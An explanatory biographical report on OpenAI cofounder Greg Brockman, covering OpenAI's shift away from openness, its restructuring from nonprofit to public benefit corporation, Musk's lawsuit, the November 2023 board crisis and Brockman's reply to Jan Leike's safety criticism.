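# Greg Brockman: from cofounder of an open nonprofit lab to funder of pro-AI politics

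## What did Brockman say OpenAI would be in 2015, and what became of its openness?

Greg Brockman (born 1987) is an American software engineer and entrepreneur who cofounded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in December 2015. He was its first chief technology officer and is now its president. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab that promised to share its work. His stake in the company is now worth tens of billions of dollars, and since 2025 he has been among the largest political donors in the United States.

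Brockman grew up in North Dakota, left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2010 to join Stripe, then a tiny payments startup, and became its first chief technology officer in 2013. AI was a side interest. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, he traced it to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, especially its idea of building a machine that learns instead of writing down every rule for it. At Stripe he ran a weekly reading group on AI safety and AI's long-term future, which he remembers as "more philosophy at the time". When he decided to leave in 2015, Stripe's cofounder Patrick Collison sent him to Sam Altman of the startup incubator Y Combinator, partly hoping Altman would persuade him to stay. Within minutes, Brockman and Altman were comparing plans to do something in AI. That August, Brockman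 wrote on his blog, he had dinner with Altman, Elon Musk, the machine learning researcher Ilya Sutskever and a few others. He and Altman then began recruiting a team.

### The founding announcement

The group hoped to steer artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Nobody knew in 2015 when such a system might arrive. OpenAI (2015) published its founding announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, on 11 December, naming Brockman and Sutskever as authors. They wrote that it was equally hard to imagine how much "human-level AI" could benefit society and how much it could damage it.

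They said OpenAI would be a nonprofit, free of any need for financial return, so that it could "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". It would share any patents with the world and strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code. This was a weaker commitment to openness than OpenAI became known for, since researchers were not required to publish and the list did not include trained models.

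In the original press release, Brockman and Sutskever wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the release that day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both have this wording. The copy now on OpenAI's website ends the sentence at "as possible", leaving out "safely", the word that best anticipated the company's later caution.

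The founders offered the wide distribution of a dangerous technology as a safety measure because their more immediate fear was its concentration in a few hands. Altman had told Musk in May 2015 that it would be good for someone other than Google to build AI first. In a March 2016 email, available in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of court exhibits and company posts, Brockman wrote that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check. He added that he would not claim to have all the answers. The argument fails if one agent can pull far ahead before the others respond.

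Brockman also saw a practical use for openness. When he sent Musk a draft of the announcement in November 2015, he wrote that its message mattered mostly for its appeal to the researchers OpenAI wanted to hire. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely, which he thought was the best way to "bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution".

### Two meanings of "open"

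A lab can call itself open because it shares its papers, code and trained models, or because it promises that everyone will share in the benefits even if it keeps the science to itself. OpenAI's 2015 announcement did not distinguish between these two meanings, but Sutskever did three weeks later.

On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman a message from a correspondent who thought that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger and linked to an essay arguing this. Sutskever replied that the essay concerned a "hard takeoff", in which AI passes very quickly from modest to overwhelming ability. If that happened, and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that as the lab got closer to its goal, it would "make sense to start being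 less open". The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later, and the archive contains no reply from Brockman.

Brockman drafted his own version that March, after a fact-checker for *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research, and sent it to Musk for approval. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach for now, but that it might later be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that in every case OpenAI would be "giving away all the benefits of all of our research". Musk thought the answer sounded good.

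These emails give mixed evidence on whether the founders told the public one thing and each other another. Brockman's draft suggests they didn't, since he wrote it for a magazine. Altman had also planned for exceptions before the launch. In November 2015 he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. But Sutskever's parenthetical remark suggests the founders were less open in public than in private, because it treats full openness as partly a temporary way to attract recruits, and the announcement didn't tell recruits that.

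The January email became public only after Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, sued it in 2024. In his complaint, quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, its largest partner. OpenAI (2024) responded on 5 March with a post that named Brockman as first author, ahead of Sutskever, John Schulman, Altman and Wojciech Zaremba. They wrote that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI" and quoted Sutskever's email as proof. The body of the post left out the email's next remark, about recruitment, but OpenAI also published the full text, and VentureBeat quoted the missing clause.

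The email is strong evidence of what Musk had accepted, but a weaker answer to people who had believed the 2015 announcement. The second meaning of "open" had also shifted by then. Brockman wrote in 2016 of giving the benefits away, but in 2024 he and his cofounders pointed to broad access to OpenAI's products, including a free version that hundreds of millions of people used.

### Publishing less

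In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles with no named authors, OpenAI first told the public to expect it to publish less. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI was publishing most of its research at the time, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing safety and policy research would become more important. This made official the reasoning Sutskever had given in 2016. The clause does not mention competition as a reason to publish less.

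Brockman took up the Charter's definition almost word for word the following March. In *The OpenAI Mission*, he and Sutskever described OpenAI's task as getting the benefits of AGI, reducing its risks and making sure the benefits reach all of humanity. They also argued that powerful systems are hard to change once deployed, citing the difficulty of adding security to the internet. If so, there is reason to hesitate before releasing a model.

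By then OpenAI had already acted on the Charter's clause. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model (a program trained to predict the next word in a text) with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), Sutskever and six colleagues said they would withhold the full model, its dataset and its training code because they feared people would use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". They cited the Charter, called the decision an experiment and admitted they were not sure it was right. Brockman did not sign the post, but they thanked him for feedback on drafts. He was therefore close to the decision, though the post does not show what he argued for.

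In May OpenAI began to call its method "staged release", which meant publishing successively larger versions of a model while watching for misuse. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Synced (2019) dates the last release to 5 November.

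Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported the day after the announcement that academics in language processing had reacted mostly badly, and that some saw no motive for withholding the model beyond media attention. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher whose response Packt Hub collected, told OpenAI that it was doing the "opposite of open" and making its results impossible to reproduce. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, called the work good, but wrote that withholding the model artificially inflated that impression, prevented replication and let OpenAI talk about saving the world while stoking fear of AI. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been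 so easy to generate and that research could not continue sustainably unless labs considered how their releases could be misused.

When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 after nine months of watching for misuse, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2, with some further training, to write white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist or anarchist propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the largest model's output, which the company considered too little for anyone to rely on the detector alone. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of that model's text 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to release the model. Withholding the model was also becoming less useful, because by August OpenAI had spoken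 with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

The lack of visible misuse could mean that the model was harmless, that the delay worked, or that nobody noticed the abuse, and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. Still, the charge that safety was a cover for competition is weak here, because OpenAI had no commercial product to protect in 2019 and eventually gave the full model away. The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity is harder to rule out, since the delay drew attention whether or not anyone intended that.

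In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), Brockman called GPT-2 the "canonical moment" when OpenAI saw that making all its work public was not necessarily good. "There's no undo button for open source," he said. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, judged the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them. The two men can both be right, because open-sourcing a model is irreversible even if the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced.

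### Selling access

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI (2020) launched an application programming interface (API) for GPT-3, which let approved developers send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and receive text back without getting a copy of the model. Brockman is the first of three named authors on the launch post, followed by Mira Murati and Peter Welinder. They gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the model. First, selling access would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that few smaller organisations could have used them anyway. Third, OpenAI could cut off a customer who used the API to cause harm, but could not withdraw access to a model it had published.

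The API supplied the missing undo button, but it also brought in revenue, so choosing it does not by itself show which motive weighed more. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, noted the risk that AI researchers would see OpenAI as "selling out". Brockman told him that OpenAI would refuse customers who broke its ethics code, such as by generating spam or harassment. Altman responded to the broader worry by saying that OpenAI could not succeed in its mission without products of this sort. OpenAI kept some of its earlier openness, as it still published a paper describing GPT-3 and its 175 billion parameters.

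OpenAI stopped doing even that with GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's architecture and size, the computing power behind it, how its dataset was built and how it was trained, citing both competition and safety. Brockman presented the model in a live video demonstration and was listed among the report's many contributors, but the report presents the decision to withhold these details as the company's. He has since pointed to a different kind of restraint, telling Stratechery that OpenAI waited about six months between finishing GPT-4 and launching it. The wait was not purely a precaution, since by his account OpenAI used the time to launch ChatGPT on an older model and get its servers ready.

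The Charter gave safety and security as the reasons for publishing less. Brockman and his colleagues listed funding first in 2020, and the company openly named competition in 2023. The critics were right that commerce shaped what OpenAI shared, but they have a weaker case that OpenAI hid this, at least after 2020.

In August 2025 OpenAI partly returned to openness by releasing gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Anyone could download the weights, the numbers learned in training, and run the models independently. OpenAI kept the training data and its most capable models private. Brockman's 2020 warning applies fully to this release because it cannot be withdrawn, and OpenAI accepted that risk for models less capable than its best.

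OpenAI did not return to openness with its most advanced models. When it announced a new model, Astra, in September 2026, Brockman was the public face of the launch, and Stratechery asked him whether the company would release any details of the model's size or architecture. "We're not talking about the internal details and architectures," he replied, without giving a reason. He gave one figure for the model, saying that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 graphics processors. In the same conversation he said that ChatGPT had a billion users, over a tenth of the world's population, and that no other technology this advanced had comparable reach.

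## Did Brockman intend OpenAI to remain a nonprofit?

Brockman also told Stratechery that OpenAI's original nonprofit form was "something that Sam had proposed" and that starting that way "made perfect sense". But he thought no existing corporate structure fully captured the mission, so OpenAI had kept devising new ones around it. He said the mission itself "is invariant". On this account, the nonprofit was only ever a means to that mission, and OpenAI could change it without betraying anyone.

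He said this nearly eleven years after the founding, when he was one of the company's largest individual shareholders. His private notes from 2017 are better evidence of what he wanted at the time. Musk's lawyers obtained them through his lawsuit against OpenAI, and both sides have since published parts of them. In the notes, written less than two years after the founding, Brockman preferred a for-profit company, would have settled for a well-funded nonprofit, and worried about how honest he was being with Musk. They do not show what he intended in December 2015, when he and Sutskever announced a lab that would not need to make a financial return.

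### The 2017 talks

By 2017, OpenAI's founders increasingly feared that building AGI would take far more capital than donations could supply, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's summary of the record in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Musk was giving $5 million a quarter and would give about $38 million in all. That autumn, OpenAI's leaders told him they would eventually need $10 billion.

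Musk was at first willing to try a for-profit company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces notes of a September 2017 call in which he asked how to move from a nonprofit to an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" that was a "B-corp or C-corp or something". By "b-corp" the founders meant a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that the law requires to weigh a stated public purpose, while a C-corp is an ordinary corporation. Sutskever preferred a new entity bound to the mission, and Musk agreed, adding that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". Musk's lawyers later quoted the call to show that he had insisted on a philanthropic OpenAI, but they omitted his mention of a B-corp or C-corp.

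The talks broke down over control. According to OpenAI, Musk said he needed full control, deserved a majority of the equity, and wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. The others refused. Brockman wrote that month that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

On 20 September Musk told his cofounders to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Brockman replied through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and was his liaison with OpenAI, that he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". This expressed a preference, which was weaker than the commitment Musk had demanded. OpenAI says that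 in October Zilis explained what a commitment would involve. Musk wanted two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement restricting them from recruiting staff away, but they never accepted these terms.

Musk then argued that OpenAI should merge with his car company, Tesla. By early November, Brockman was therefore comparing three options. OpenAI could become a for-profit company, remain a nonprofit that might run out of money, or become part of Tesla.

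### The entry of 6 November 2017

Brockman wrote a long journal entry that day, partly to record conversations with Altman, Sutskever and Musk. After breakfast with Sutskever, he wrote that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". Musk's lawyers cited this as proof that his cofounders "secretly had other plans". OpenAI answered that the two men were open to staying in the nonprofit if it could raise enough money, and that Musk and his staff already knew what they preferred.

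The surrounding text supports the first half of that answer. Sutskever had told the others that he could "be made happy in the non-profit world", and Altman wanted whatever would keep Brockman and Sutskever motivated. Right after the line about the b-corp, Brockman added that it was "not super clear how we get there". Elsewhere he wrote that the b-corp would have been their first choice but that "we prefer the non-profit to tesla", and the entry ends up with a ranked list of options:

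1. a b-corp with an "appropriate control structure"
2. a nonprofit with "lots of funding"
3. quitting and "doing our own thing"

The list suggests that Brockman had no settled plan to convert OpenAI, since he probably wouldn't have needed the second and third items if he had. But it also shows that he wasn't attached to the nonprofit for its own sake, because he ranked it second and only on condition that it had plenty of money.

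In the most quoted lines of his notes, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote this after a meeting at which he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and called the notes the most damaging piece of evidence that Musk had been deceived. On that reading, Brockman was admitting to the deception. According to OpenAI, he meant that it would be deceptive to accept Musk's terms and then set up a for-profit company anyway, which was a reason to refuse them.

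OpenAI has the better reading of this passage. In the text it published, the lines come before Brockman's notes of what Musk told him and lead into a draft of what to say instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". He seems to have been looking for a statement that would still be true in three months. According to his notes, he and Sutskever told Musk that they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit and raise money there. Musk doubted that anyone would give them $10 billion but encouraged them to try, and Brockman thought the meeting could not have gone better.

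Later in the entry, Brockman's words are harder to defend. He wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that he could not see OpenAI becoming a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". He predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him", because they still wanted the for-profit, "just without him". The word "correctly" suggests that he thought the accusation would be fair. Musk's lawyers left out "just without him" when they quoted the sentence, though the words help their case. OpenAI says it had shared its preference with Musk's side, but its example is a conversation with Zilis about a b-corp with Musk, while the entry concerns one without him.

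After the meeting he added that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting to a b-corp without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk took this as evidence that Brockman knew the later restructuring was wrong. OpenAI points out that the founders didn't remove Musk from the board, and quotes the same entry on Sutskever's feeling that they "morally should not be kicking elon out". In these remarks Brockman condemns taking the organisation away from Musk and, at least that day, argues himself out of doing it. The remarks don't settle whether he would find a conversion acceptable if Musk left of his own accord.

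Brockman's resolve did not last long. Within days, according to the FindLaw text of the order, he wrote a note headed "our plan", saying that it would be nice "to be making the billions" and that they had been thinking "maybe we should flip to a for profit". OpenAI's post does not discuss this note. In January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". "Try our best" is not a guarantee, so the record does not prove that he made a false promise. It is much stronger evidence that he let Musk believe he cared more about the nonprofit than he did.

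### The capped-profit company

Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018. According to OpenAI, he had agreed in January that it would raise $10 billion by selling digital tokens through a for-profit subsidiary, then changed his mind and decided that OpenAI was bound to fail against Google. He kept paying the rent on OpenAI's offices until September 2020.

In March 2018, Altman described to Microsoft a plan for a commercial venture in AI hardware and services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plan. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

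A year later OpenAI created its for-profit arm. Brockman and Sutskever (2019) announced it on 11 March in *OpenAI LP*, so Brockman was publicly responsible for explaining the change. They called it a "capped-profit" company, meaning that investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. The first investors included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn.

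For those first investors, the limit was 100 times what they put in. If a $10 million investment generated $1.5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the remaining $500 million. Later investors got lower limits. According to the order, Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it agreed to invest in 2019, up to $12 billion on $2 billion in 2021, and up to $60 billion on $10 billion in 2023. The last limit was to grow by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

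The nonprofit, however, would be paid last. A witness testifying on OpenAI's behalf put the company's total cap "north of $250 billion", and investors and employees had to receive that much before the nonprofit got any of the excess. Musk's lawyers called the cap "illusory", but it looked less so once OpenAI's value had soared. A forum post, *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, calculated that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, a valuation of $300 billion would already put the first investors at their limit. By then the cap was a real restriction on them, even though the nonprofit might still be waiting for its share.

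The nonprofit's board was meant to keep control. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman sat on it, but TechCrunch reported that people with a financial interest could hold only a minority of the seats. Only the other directors could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence* named Brockman as chief technology officer of the new company, so he was both a director of the nonprofit and an executive of the business it was supposed to supervise.

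When Microsoft invested that July, Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the deal did not contradict OpenAI's founding philosophy. He said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse any licence that went against its mission. The contract was less flexible than he suggested, because it gave Microsoft the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source it.

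Brockman had called a conversion morally bankrupt in his journal, but the 2019 company is defensible by the standard he set there because Musk had left by choice. The nonprofit also survived, though OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of it, leaving it with mostly the power to govern and a distant claim on profits. Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither, though he did ask OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company. The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the details of the cap.

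### The public benefit corporation

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit arrangement with the kind of company Brockman had ranked first in 2017. The new structure resulted from nearly a year of negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026). The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, which must advance its stated mission and consider all its stakeholders. Ordinary shares replaced capped returns.

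| Owner | Share of OpenAI Group PBC |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% |
| Microsoft | 27% |
| Other investors and employees | 47% |

The Foundation's share was worth about $130 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion at the time. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which gives it the right to acquire more shares later, but PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how many.

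The Foundation holds barely a quarter of the shares, so its control depends on special governance rights, chiefly the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI therefore describes it as a "controlling non-profit". Law professors Murray and Andhov agree that it has control in form, but call OpenAI in practice "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". The two descriptions are compatible because the Foundation can overrule investors if its directors choose to, but has a financial reason not to, since its shares make it rich.

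### Musk's lawsuit

Musk filed his federal case in August 2024, alleging among other things that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by accepting money for a specific charitable purpose and then using it for something else. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. She wrote that whether a charitable trust existed at all "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

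The judge's order of 15 January 2026 sent the case to trial. OpenAI argued that Musk had made a general gift with no conditions, and that he had no standing to sue because much of his money had passed through intermediaries. She rejected the argument about standing and found a genuine dispute over whether Musk had attached two conditions, that OpenAI stay open source and stay a nonprofit. On the fraud claim, she wrote that Brockman's journal notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive", and quoted the lines about the lie and about not being honest with Musk.

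The judge did not find that Brockman had deceived anyone. At that stage a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side resisting dismissal, here Musk, and decide only whether there is a dispute to try. But Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, told Bloomberg that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026). OpenAI called the suit baseless harassment and published its longer extracts from the journal the next day. Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April, two days before the trial began (AI Law Wiki, *Musk v Altman et al*), so the jury never had to decide the question on which the judge had found the journal most relevant.

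The journal still came up when Brockman testified on 4 May. He disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion and, according to Newsday (2026), testified that he had put none of his own money into the company. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, his stake was about 3.5 percent of the company. Altman has no disclosed equity.

Steven Molo, another of Musk's lawyers, asked Brockman about a line from the September 2017 note on getting out from Musk: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He asked why Brockman had not given most of his fortune to OpenAI's foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The line shows that Brockman was considering his own wealth when he weighed Musk's terms, and a nonprofit could never have made him a billionaire. It does not show how much this mattered compared with his other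 reasons. The same note mentions his fear of Musk's control, and OpenAI did need capital, which Musk himself thought donors would never provide. Still, the 2015 announcement had promised to build value for everyone rather than shareholders, and less than two years later Brockman was privately setting a figure for his own share.

On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Goldman gives the time limit as three years, which put the cut-off in August 2021. The judge's January order listed several warnings from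 before then, including the two drafts from Altman and Musk's public remark in September 2020 that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether the restructuring had broken it, or whether Brockman and Altman had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and insisted that the two men had stolen a charity, but the court did not decide that claim either way.

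Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026. Murray and Andhov expect the court to consider only a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed.

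## Where did Brockman stand in OpenAI's disputes over leadership and safety?

Musk's lawsuit also produced sworn testimony about the five days in November 2023 when Altman and Brockman lost their positions at OpenAI and then returned. Brockman was then president and chairman of the board. He sided with Altman within hours, and his loyalty helps explain why he runs so much of the company today.

### The November 2023 crisis

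Around noon on Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Within half an hour Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, invited Brockman to a video call. By Brockman's account, posted that night, Sutskever told him that he was losing his board seat but was vital to the company and would keep his job. Brockman would report to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had made interim chief executive.

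The board tried to remove Altman without losing Brockman, but Brockman wrote to the staff the same day, "Based on today's news, i quit." He added that he still believed in the mission of creating safe AGI. Three senior researchers resigned too.

The next morning, Brockman designed a backup company called "Phoenix" at Altman's house, he said in an April 2026 interview with the podcast Farnam Street. They never needed it. On 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

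Altman and Brockman had returned to OpenAI by 22 November, but the deal did not restore their board seats. Altman regained his in March 2024, when the board also appointed three new directors. Brockman was not among them. He remained president but no longer had a formal role in overseeing the company.

### What colleagues said about him

The board had also heard complaints about Brockman. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in her 2025 book *The Optimist* that Sutskever gave the directors a document alleging that Brockman had bullied colleagues. Murati had complained that Brockman's relationship with Altman made it impossible for her to do her job.

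The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that, according to current and former employees, Brockman had no direct reports and joined whatever projects he liked. They said he often demanded late changes that Murati then had to smooth over. Employees had asked Altman for years to rein him in.

Sutskever confirmed in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he had sent the board a memo critical of Brockman, along with a longer one about Altman. His testimony does not establish that the allegations against Brockman were true. He also testified that most of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Murati, so their criticisms of the company's leaders were not entirely independent.

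When Stratechery asked Brockman in September 2026 what had happened, he blamed "interpersonal tensions" that "we had not sufficiently gotten ahead of". He concluded that hard conversations should happen earlier. He saw no direct link to the sudden success of ChatGPT, though he thought everyone at OpenAI felt the stakes more as the technology advanced. His account is compatible with his colleagues' complaints, but he described a shared failure and did not mention that some of the complaints were about him.

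### Was safety at issue?

Several people with inside knowledge denied that the board had fired Altman over safety. Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati as interim chief executive for a few days, said the board had not acted on any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI said that an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale had attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust unrelated to product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders cannot check that summary against the evidence.

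Helen Toner, a director who voted to fire Altman, said that he had misled the board "on multiple occasions" about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told it about the launch of ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*). The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of material for the board, in which they accused Altman of misleading executives and directors, particularly about safety.

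These accounts fit together if the directors mainly doubted Altman's honesty. They could conclude that they were unable to supervise safety while doubting what he told them, even if they did not oppose any particular model. Safety was therefore part of the case against Altman, though probably not the immediate cause of his removal. The known complaints against Brockman concern how he worked with people, so "interpersonal tensions" describes his case better than Altman's. None of this evidence suggests that the board removed Brockman for his views on safety.

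### The reply to Jan Leike

Six months later, Brockman had to answer a charge that was plainly about safety. In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024.

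Leike explained his resignation on X on 17 May, saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He also thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including security and monitoring.

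Brockman posted a reply the next day, signed by himself and Altman. They thanked Leike and made three main claims about OpenAI's record and strategy:

1. **OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and opportunities.** They said it had called for international governance of AGI before such calls were popular, and had helped pioneer ways of testing AI systems for catastrophic risks. Brockman had in fact co-written a proposal for international oversight a year earlier. But Leike's complaint was about priorities inside the company, which this did not address.
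2. **OpenAI had been laying the foundations for safe deployment.** They cited the work done to release GPT-4 safely and later improvements in detecting abuse. This was their nearest answer to the charge about "shiny products". It showed that OpenAI did safety work on its products, but not what happened when safety and product teams wanted the same people or computers.
3. **The future would be harder than the past.** They said OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes, and pointed to its Preparedness Framework, a document that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. Here they partly agreed with Leike about the next generations of models. They did not say how much more staff or money the work would get.

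They also wrote that they did not yet know when future systems would meet their safety bar, and that delaying releases for this reason was acceptable. They listed "world-class security" among the things OpenAI would need. These commitments were more useful than the account of past achievements because outsiders could later compare them with what the company did.

Altman and Brockman did not mention the promised 20 percent. TechYes (2024) cited reports that OpenAI had denied Leike's team computing power before disbanding it. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that May, citing about six people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never met the commitment and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The promise covered four years, so OpenAI could in principle have made up the shortfall later, but it disbanded the team within a year. Altman and Brockman did not say how much computing power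 the team had received, which would have answered Leike's most specific charge, or discuss the disagreement over priorities that had led him to resign.

Their reply did not stop other researchers from leaving, as Leike had. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that resignations had decimated the AGI safety staff. Some of these researchers may have left for better offers.

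### The sabbatical

Brockman began a leave of absence that same month and planned to stay away for the rest of 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that he called it his "first time to relax" since helping start OpenAI nine years earlier. Around the time he announced his leave, Schulman, another cofounder, left for the rival company Anthropic to focus on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

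The Wall Street Journal gave another reason the following month, reporting that employees' concerns about Brockman's conduct had continued into 2024 and that he and Altman had agreed he should take leave. Both explanations could be true, since Brockman could have been exhausted after nine years and also a source of friction, but they differ over whether the break was simply his own choice. Stratechery later asked him whether the sabbatical was connected with the events of 2023. He talked about that year's tensions but did not say whether they were connected with his leave.

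He returned in November, several weeks early. In a memo to staff that Bloomberg obtained, he said he and Altman had been working out a new role for him, focused on significant technical challenges. Murati, who had complained that his closeness to Altman undermined her, had resigned in September. There is no public evidence that her departure was a condition of his return.

### Running products and operations

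Brockman's role expanded well beyond technical work in 2026. When Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, went on medical leave, he temporarily took over her work. On 15 May OpenAI formally put him in charge of product strategy in addition to AI infrastructure, according to a Wired report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). In a memo quoted in The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*, he told staff that the aim was "to win across both consumer and enterprise".

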